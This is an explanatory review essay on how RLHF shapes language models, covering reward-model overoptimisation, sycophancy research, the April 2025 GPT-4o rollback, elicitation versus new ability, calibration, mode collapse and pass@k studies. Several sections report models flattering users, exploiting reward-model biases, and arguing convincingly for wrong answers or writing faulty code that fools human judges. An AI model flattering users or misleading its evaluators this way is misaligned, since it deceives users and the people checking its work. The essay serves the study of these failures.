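The most familiar of these faults was a preference for length. If longer answers are consistently better in the comparisons, a reward model can learn that longer is always better, even at lengths it has never seen. Gao and colleagues mention that OpenAI's policies in the InstructGPT setting sometimes wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Similarly, the Reddit reward model often failed to recognise that a shortened summary was an improvement.

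Later work found the same thing elsewhere. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on users' votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the policy trained against it wrote long answers of lower quality (listed in Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*).

Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation, because length is only one of the easy features that a policy can exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. A length correction changed how much quality the policy gained at a given distance, but may have made overoptimisation worse.

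### Agreeing with the user

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023), which Anthropic first released in December 2022, tested for it by putting a short biography of the user before a multiple-choice question. In one, a doctoral student says that private firms have too much influence on language research, then asks whether the model agrees. In others, the user holds the opposite view. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time.

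Human feedback doesn't seem to have caused this, since the rate was about the same before reinforcement learning as after 1,000 steps of it. Perez and colleagues suggested that the models had picked up the habit from online discussions between like-minded people. The reward models scored agreeing answers more highly, so reinforcement learning did not discourage it. Not all base models behave this way, though. OpenAI's base models, later tested on the language-research part of the test, sided with the user only slightly more than half the time, regardless of size.

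Other kinds of fine-tuning can also make models more likely to agree with users. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that a Google model fine-tuned on instructions, without human comparisons, repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested which features of an answer predicted that people would prefer it. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human comparison data in terms of 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed its chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

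They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. In more ordinary use, selecting answers with this reward model made them less likely to repeat a user's mistake, but reinforcement learning for Claude 2 made that more likely.

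*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) further narrows the criticism of human comparisons. In three sets of comparisons, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

However, optimisation could turn a bias too small to notice in the data into one that is obvious in the model. Suppose labellers choose the answer that agrees with the user 51.2% of the time, which is a reward lead of 0.05 in the Bradley–Terry formula. At InstructGPT's KL weight of 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the relative odds of an answer with that lead by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. If a fifth of the starting model's answers endorsed a user's false belief, and all of those had the 0.05 lead over the rest, their share would rise to 75%. Real training stops short of that optimum.

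*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general condition under which optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs. Broadly, this happens when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. The effect nearly disappears if the starting model is already confident enough to give the same verdict whatever the user believes.

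### Wrong answers that convince people

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise. Wen and colleagues used tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF could also make people worse at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

One task was to answer a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this task twice, once using a reward model trained on judgements of such arguments and once using a general reward model trained on users' preferences between chatbots. The other task was to write a program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests. This was an automatic substitute for human checking, based on how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

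For the final test they hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
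|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved more of the answers, but hardly more of them were correct. With the task-specific reward model, judges were wrong more often than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the judges had not become careless. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

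Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll then found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the reward models never received the passage, so they had no way to identify the right answer. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to answer the question. Training could therefore only teach the policy to be more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passage and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

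*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts texts short.

The criticism seems right about the paper's largest claim. The question-answering results show what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about the truth, but they do not show that ordinary training on human feedback misleads people, because a company would normally let both models see the text. The judges in the final test had the whole passage and were still fooled more often, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that test. The programming result is less affected, although the software cut off about a third of the problem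 descriptions there as well.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 a similar fault reached the public through ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

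Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI could not easily turn that impression into a score, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and later described that as "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the scores were good.

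InstructGPT's labellers followed instructions to compare answers to other people's questions, whereas ChatGPT's users rated replies to themselves, often on personal matters. A user may give a reply a thumbs-up because they enjoy being flattered. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

### How far the remedies go

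The best-supported remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the newest model's answers. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week, retraining both the reward model and the policy. To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, they compared two policies trained with about 44,000 comparisons each. One set used only answers from early models, while the other was split equally between answers from early models, answers selected by a reward model, and answers from the latest models trained with feedback. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set.

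Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeated rounds should help. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each and the same constants throughout, true quality ends up $\beta d \log k$ higher than in a single round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. But new comparisons correct only the reward model's mistakes about what judges like, so if the judges like flattery, every round will reward it.

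In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the policy was no better than one trained without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. Bai and colleagues thought that their own small penalty might have been unnecessary. Stopping early prevents damage, but developers need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

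Clearer instructions to raters should help when the raters know the right answer but were given the wrong task. For its harmlessness data, for example, Anthropic had asked people to pick the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed little of what a really good reply to a harmful request would look like. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the resulting policy by training it on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to ask for the best reply in future. They noted that this would need clearer instructions, because in early versions of the task people sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke a harmful one, which led to errors in the data. They did not measure how much clearer instructions would help. Instructions can also introduce a new bias, as InstructGPT's hedging suggests.

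Sharma and colleagues gave the instruction to the reward model instead. They added a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation, and the reward model then chose consistently less sycophantic answers. The effect was limited on misconceptions, where the reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers from a model prompted to agree with the user. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary Claude 2 reward model still chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because for some questions none of the answers was truthful.

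Other remedies directly target the model's agreement with the user. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* reports that Google's models repeated a user's opinion up to 10% less often after extra training on examples in which a statement's truth does not depend on that opinion. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from increasing during training. Developers have to know about a bias before they can use either method, and in April 2025 OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy before release.

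None of these methods helps much when the judges cannot tell what is true. Sharma and colleagues' human raters, who had no internet access, chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, and asking them to value truth more would not have given them the knowledge they lacked. Researchers have since tried giving judges AI-written critiques. In one encouraging result from Wen and colleagues, models trained on whether their answers were correct got more answers right, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

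## Whether human feedback added ability or brought out what was there

Human feedback clearly changed how models wrote, but it is less clear whether it made them able to do anything new. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean bringing out an ability that the base model already has. If training on feedback is mostly elicitation, more feedback makes a model easier to use, but the base model still limits what it can do. If the training teaches new abilities, more feedback could make a model able to do much more than the base model could.

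When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it wrote that the training could be thought of as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting alone. OpenAI reasoned that the model could learn only a limited amount this way, because the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This reasoning works well for knowledge, since 13,000 example answers cannot contain much chemistry or law. It works less well for behaviour, which a little training can change a great deal, as happened when GPT-4o was trained on the 6,000 pieces of insecure code.

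### The best styles on the internet

Schulman gave a fuller version of the elicitation view on Talk RL in October 2022. He described the base model as an ensemble of internet writers and said that supervised fine-tuning and human feedback both narrow that range, so that the model imitates the best style or the best person in its training data. The instructions given to labellers determine what "best" means.

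He thought feedback probably changed more than style. A model can predict text better if it can tell whether the statements in a prompt are true, so a base model probably keeps track of truth to some extent. Reinforcement learning might then train the model to aim for true answers, whereas imitation would only train it to sound like a reliable source. He admitted that it would be hard to find out whether a model was doing this. Even on this account, the knowledge comes from pretraining, and feedback only changes how the model uses it.

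The formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty is consistent with this view, because that policy is the starting model with its answers reweighted by reward. Reweighting can't produce an answer whose starting probability is zero, but a language model gives every token some probability at every step, so no answer is ruled out. The reweighting can also be enormous. With InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02, an answer that the starting model gives once in a billion attempts could become a near certainty if its reward were 1 point higher than that of the other answers.

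In this strict sense every possible answer is "already there", including a correct proof of any theorem that has a proof short enough to write down. A useful test must measure how hard it is to get the same performance from the base model by other means, such as a better prompt or more attempts.

### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model with the version trained with RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams written for people, including university admission tests and school exams in subjects from art history to physics. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

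The gap between model generations was far larger. On a simulated bar exam, which includes essays, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, in roughly the bottom 10% of test takers, while GPT-4 scored 298, in roughly the top 10%.

Multiple-choice questions suit a base model, however, because the format makes it obvious what should come next. Given an essay question, a base model might continue with more essay questions, just as GPT-3 followed the request about the moon landing with more requests. The equal averages are good evidence about knowledge and reasoning on short questions, but they don't show how much feedback helps with longer written work. Gains on some exams could also have cancelled out losses on others.

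RLHF did considerably improve GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The base model had scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained any of the benchmark's questions. If it contained none, the result still fits Schulman's account fairly well. GPT-4 had presumably read both the misconceptions and the corrections, and feedback made it more likely to choose the corrections.

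Two of OpenAI's examples illustrate the difference between selecting an answer and having the knowledge it requires. The trained model rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when asked to complete the name of a guitarist and rock singer called Elvis who was an actor's son, it chose Presley rather than the correct answer, Perkins. A general tendency to reject well-known sayings is enough to answer the first question, but the second requires a fact about a less famous Elvis.

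### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Training with human feedback made GPT-4's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities were close to this ideal, but after the feedback training they were much further from it.

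The two training objectives explain why this can happen. Suppose a model has seen evidence that answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. In pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Schulman said on Talk RL that this objective strongly encourages calibration.

Now suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Choosing A every time earns 0.6 on average. Choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns only

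$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

Reinforcement learning therefore pushes A's probability towards 1, although the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right. A KL penalty at InstructGPT's setting does little to prevent this. If A's average reward is 0.2 higher than B's, the best policy raises the odds of A from 1.5:1 to about 33,000:1.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes the same pattern more generally. Pretrained models often have well-calibrated probabilities, and RLHF skews them towards the answers that were already more likely. The model may still have the underlying information. Schulman thought models had what they needed to judge their own uncertainty, and that getting them to express it about as well as a person does was not an insurmountable problem. But if the probabilities of a model trained with RLHF are read as forecasts, they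 are overconfident.

### Small models lost ability and large ones gained

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of several sizes on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense, before and after training on human feedback, and averaged the scores. When the prompt contained no worked examples, small models scored lower after the training, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher. When the prompt contained worked examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after the training.

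The second result is good evidence that feedback brought out an ability the base model already had, because the base model performed just as well when given a few examples in the prompt. The large models' gain also did not appear on TriviaQA, which mainly tests whether a model can recall a fact.

Programming gave a similar result. Bai and colleagues gave feedback training on ordinary conversation to models already trained on code. The models then solved more problems on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The conversations were unlikely to have taught them Python, and Bai and colleagues presumed that the models had become better at following instructions in general.

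The losses in small models may instead come from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an earlier skill. Larger models are less prone to this, which Bai and colleagues expected helped to explain their results. They warned that alignment research done only on small models could lead to the wrong conclusions.

Model size cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored lower on several benchmarks after this training. OpenAI first fine-tuned on labellers' example answers and used reward models of at most 6 billion parameters, while Anthropic skipped that fine-tuning and used reward models of up to 52 billion. It is unclear which of the differences between their methods mattered.

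### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If feedback mostly selects a style in this way, a small number of good examples might do the same job.

To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

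Paid judges then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. The table counts ties in LIMA's favour.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

These opponents all had different base models, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining. Zhou and colleagues removed this difference by fine-tuning LIMA's base model, LLaMA, on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, and judges tended to prefer LIMA's answers to this model's as well. In further tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers both helped, but more examples of the same kind did not necessarily help.

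Their experiment with conversation is even more suggestive. None of the 1,000 training examples was a conversation, yet the model could hold a coherent one, and adding just 30 sample conversations made it much better. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model to converse, so it must have picked up most of that ability from pretraining and learned from the examples when to use it.

The hypothesis has less support where style matters less. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two copies of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, each trained on 1,000 examples. One copy was trained on the LIMA examples and the other on examples of the task it would be tested on, either school mathematics or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The task-specific examples gave much better results.

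So learning to sound like a helpful assistant does not bring out everything a model can do. Elicitation could still explain the result, though, because 1,000 solved problems are very few to learn mathematics from. They may have shown the model how to lay out a calculation it could already perform. A small dataset can also fail to bring out abilities it does not cover, as Chirkova and Nikoulina found when they tested a LIMA-trained model in languages other than English.

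### Better generalisation, less variety

LIMA shows that supervised fine-tuning can achieve a lot, but not whether reinforcement learning would have achieved more from the same starting point. Kirk and colleagues made that comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to unfamiliar inputs, but it reduced the variety of the models' outputs.

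The first finding agrees with OpenAI's early work on summaries, where training a model to imitate Reddit summaries did not help it summarise the news, but training it with feedback on Reddit summaries did. One plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning trains a model on text that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers and so corrects the mistakes it actually makes. If so, reinforcement learning would bring out an ability more reliably, without necessarily adding one.

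As an example of the second finding, Leike told Filan that when someone asked InstructGPT for a joke, it would tell one of about five. RLHF, he said, is "not good at optimizing for distributions of answers". He also thought this created bias, because the model ends up giving the answer its labellers favour most, which depends heavily on who they are. Base models, by contrast, seemed to him more creative than any single person, because they can draw on the whole range of what people have written.

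Researchers often measure variety by entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the model's answer. A model that picks evenly from 1,000 jokes has an entropy of about 10 bits, and one that picks evenly from five has about 2.3. The reward doesn't encourage variety, because it scores each answer separately. A joke gets the same score the hundredth time as the first, and even a slight preference for one joke grows during training.

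This narrowing can be useful when a user asks a factual question, since most of the variety in the answers consists of mistakes. It is a loss for someone who wants ideas for a story, which fits the complaint from OpenAI's customers that InstructGPT was less creative than the base models. It could also make a model worse at hard problems if training removes the one unusual approach that works.

### The wrong model

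Some of the early evidence about variety came from a model that OpenAI had not trained with reinforcement learning. In November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published a post, now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about text-davinci-002, the version of InstructGPT that many people were using through OpenAI's service. The post reported that the model assigned much higher probability to its outputs than the base model did and kept producing the same few answers, a pattern known as mode collapse. The original title attributed this to RLHF, but the post now opens with a correction, based on "multiple credible sources", that the model was not trained with RLHF.

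OpenAI had given a hint in January, when a footnote to its InstructGPT announcement mentioned that the models available to customers used a "similar but slightly different" training method. Few readers realised what this meant. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes discussions with dozens of people over several months about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF", in which nobody objected.

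OpenAI later published an index of its models that explained the difference. It had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, a method of supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had scored 7 out of 7, but had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model. Text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model than the original GPT-3, so the two differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

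People still disagree about how much of this was OpenAI's fault. In the discussion of *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one commenter wrote that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that its documentation was easy to misread and it did little to clear up the confusion. Someone replied by asking for one example of a person who had read the documentation correctly between January and October 2022.

Even after the correction, RLHF may still have indirectly reduced the variety of text-davinci-002's outputs. A commenter on the update reported that Leike, when asked which models had written the top-rated outputs, said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained by reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have learned to reproduce patterns in their outputs. The supervised method can also reduce variety without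 RLHF. If labellers give one joke top marks half the time and another a quarter of the time, training on the top-rated outputs doubles the first joke's odds relative to the second, and five rounds multiply them by 32.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 lost more variety than the RLHF model did, and that RLHF models sometimes have more varied outputs than base models. This conflicts with a simple reading of Kirk and colleagues' result, but their controlled comparison is better evidence because the OpenAI models differed in training data as well as method. Any 2022 study that draws conclusions about RLHF from text-davinci-002 is in fact about supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers.

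### Rewards that a program can check

People have since had the same argument about reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Nobody has to judge the answers, so the training can run on a very large scale, and flattery doesn't raise the reward.

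OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made large advances in mathematics and programming with this method. Both write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Many researchers came to believe that such models were discovering new ways to reason, such as checking their own work, much as game-playing programs had discovered new strategies at Go. The title of another paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), sums up the hopeful view of reinforcement learning (SFT is supervised fine-tuning).

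Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, disagreed. They argued that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already find, and adds no new kind of reasoning. Their evidence depends on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure is meant to show which problems a model can solve at all.

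For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each of ten test problems on any one attempt. Training might then raise that chance to 80% on seven of the problems and lower it to zero on the other three.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 4 | 19% | 70% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |
| 256 | 100% | 70% |

The base model's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is $1 - 0.95^k$. The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 24 attempts.

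In a real experiment nobody knows the true chance of success, so researchers generate n answers, count the number c that are correct, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers in which every answer is wrong. For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

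Yue and colleagues found curves that cross like those in the example when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a hard competition test, one trained model led by nearly 30 points on a single attempt, but its base model overtook it with more attempts. On another benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. As training went on, accuracy on a single attempt rose while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

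They also checked whether the base models had just been lucky. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, especially if it makes many attempts. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of these, with at least one sound argument for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound arguments for 23. The results were similar for code, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass every test.

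In another analysis, the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's reasoning, which suggests that the base model could have written it. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, however, often did extend the range of problems the model could solve, presumably because those answers contained reasoning it would not have produced on its own.

### Why reliability can count as a new ability

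These results are good evidence that much of the gain from this training, in the models tested, came from eliciting existing ability. They are weaker evidence that the training reduced ability. If the trained model in the example had a 0.1% chance of solving each of the three problems it seemed to have lost, it would still have about a three in four chance of failing all 256 attempts at any one of them. Pass@k therefore can't distinguish an ability that has gone from one that has become very rare. It can also overstate ability, as Yue and colleagues noted, because random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given enough attempts. They answered that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number.

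Sampling many answers is practical only for someone who can recognise the correct one. A mathematician with a program for checking proofs can use a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts, but a patient who gets 100 different diagnoses can't tell which is right. Most uses depend on the model's first answer, and by that standard the training added a great deal of ability.

The distinction between reliability and ability also breaks down on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must go right, and a base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts, so it has about a 0.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the task 61% of the time. This would count as a new ability under pass@256, even though the base model could already do each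 step most of the time.

A model can learn from such a task only if it sometimes succeeds. Many of these training methods draw a group of answers to each problem and reinforce those that did better than the group's average. If every answer fails, none is reinforced. With 16 answers per problem and a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one group in 625 would contain a success. Meanwhile the training keeps improving the model on problems it can already solve, which may be one reason Yue and colleagues saw accuracy rise while the range of solvable problems narrowed.

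Their critics think that better training can avoid this outcome. *ProRL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training continues for long enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum in which a model works up from easier problems to harder ones. In the 50-step example, the model would succeed often enough on short tasks to learn from them, and as it got better at each step, it would start to succeed on longer tasks.

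Yue and colleagues had limited their conclusion to the methods of the time. They suggested longer training, better exploration and tasks in which a model acts, receives the result and acts again. Their experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the results do not establish a limit for the much more capable systems of 2026.

InstructGPT's training offered little opportunity for this kind of growth. It rewarded single, mostly short answers that pleased a labeller, and it had no harder tasks for the model to work up to. The results from GPT-4 and Anthropic's large models suggest that this sort of feedback did little to change the knowledge and reasoning ability a model had gained in pretraining.

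## What people expected, and how the forecasts have fared

Few people at OpenAI seem to have expected human feedback on its own to lead to general intelligence. In the statements dated 2022 and early 2023, the biggest hopes were for larger models or AI in general, and the people who worked most closely on human feedback were fairly cautious.

### What OpenAI's researchers said at the time

Ouyang and colleagues made no prediction about AGI. They called the AI systems of the day "still fairly limited" and presented InstructGPT as an attempt to align existing models. Fortune's reporter on the release (2022) took a similar view, writing that it was "not clear we're very close to achieving AGI" but good to know that companies like OpenAI were thinking hard about alignment.

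Schulman answered a listener's question on Talk RL in October 2022 about his median estimate of when AGI would arrive. He thought it was not too far away, but expected many false starts. In "five years or so", he expected AI to be better than people at most of their current jobs. He added that this did not mean all jobs, and that the change would probably be gradual, over 10 or 15 years, as people found out what AI was good at and where they wanted to stay in control.

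He did not base this forecast on InstructGPT. He called reinforcement learning an "almost essential component" of training AGI because it can optimise any objective that depends on an agent's behaviour. Rewarding a model for a single well-liked answer is only one narrow use of reinforcement learning.

No OpenAI employee seems to have left a well-known first-person account of expecting AGI from the early RLHF models. The existing recollections suggest more modest expectations. In an interview after GPT-4's release, Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that no one at OpenAI was "that excited" about ChatGPT, because the company had already finished training the much stronger GPT-4. Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff had tried the chatbot and liked it, but they didn't rave about it.

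Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human preferences, may have expected even less. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* recalled him thinking it quite unlikely that RLHF would have an effect as large as ChatGPT's, but admitted that this memory might be wrong. The commenter remembered him arguing that people keen on capabilities would already have been working on RLHF if the lack of it were holding back commercial use. People whose high hopes failed are less likely to write about them, so these recollections can't show that nobody at OpenAI had such hopes.

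### Hopes for scale were a separate matter

The boldest statements of 2022 were about the size of models. On 9 February, two weeks after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that the large neural networks of the time might be "slightly conscious". Because this claim is about experience, no later test of ability can settle it.

In May 2022, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a research director there, replied to a sceptical article, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He thought the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data. Gato was trained to imitate recorded examples, without human comparisons, so his optimism was not based on RLHF.

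Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, had argued the opposite in March in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an article in the magazine Nautilus. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how models get steadily better at predicting text as they grow larger. Marcus objected that predicting text is not the same as understanding it. He also pointed out that the laws were only regularities observed so far, like Moore's law about computer chips, and might not last. Large models still made things up, he argued, which ruled them out wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

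The InstructGPT results could not settle which of these two positions was right. OpenAI had made a model more useful without making it bigger, which is some evidence against the idea that only scale mattered. But the largest InstructGPT model still invented facts, so Marcus's complaint about reliability still applied.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letdown

ChatGPT gained over a million users within days of its release on 30 November 2022. Less than two weeks later, Sam Altman warned on Twitter that it was "incredibly limited", but good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness". He thought it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important.

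By then people were already speculating about GPT-4, which was rumoured to have as many as 100 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (January 2023), Altman called the rumour mill ridiculous. "People are begging to be disappointed," he said, and they would be, because they seemed to expect an actual AGI and OpenAI did not have one. He was hardly making a forecast, since GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out.

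Altman forecast that the transition to AGI would be "much blurrier" and more gradual than people thought, with huge disagreement about when to declare victory. Tech Monitor printed "blurrier" as "earlier", which turns a remark about a vague boundary into a prediction of an early date. The same article quotes him calling these technologies "impressive but not robust", because they do well in a demonstration but show weaknesses with longer use.

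By July 2023 Leike was co-leading an OpenAI team that wanted an AI system to take over most of its research on alignment. He told Filan that the team had tried hard to use GPT-4 for this, but it was "just not very useful" because it was not smart enough. He had in mind small, well-defined jobs, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiments, rather than months of independent work. Such jobs might take a few thousand tokens, so GPT-4 was too weak for some short tasks as well as long ones.

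### Why good answers misled people

Most people judged these models by reading one short answer at a time, as OpenAI's labellers did. Schulman told Manke that the models were trained to produce "a single message that gets high approval from a human reader". In a post that Simon Willison quoted in August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check", which measures what looks good to raters and not whether the model has solved the problem.

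Someone who writes a clear explanation of a tax rule can usually apply the rule, because most people learn to do both together. A language model can learn to write the explanation from other explanations, and its fluency is then poor evidence of the other skills that a person who wrote as well would usually have.

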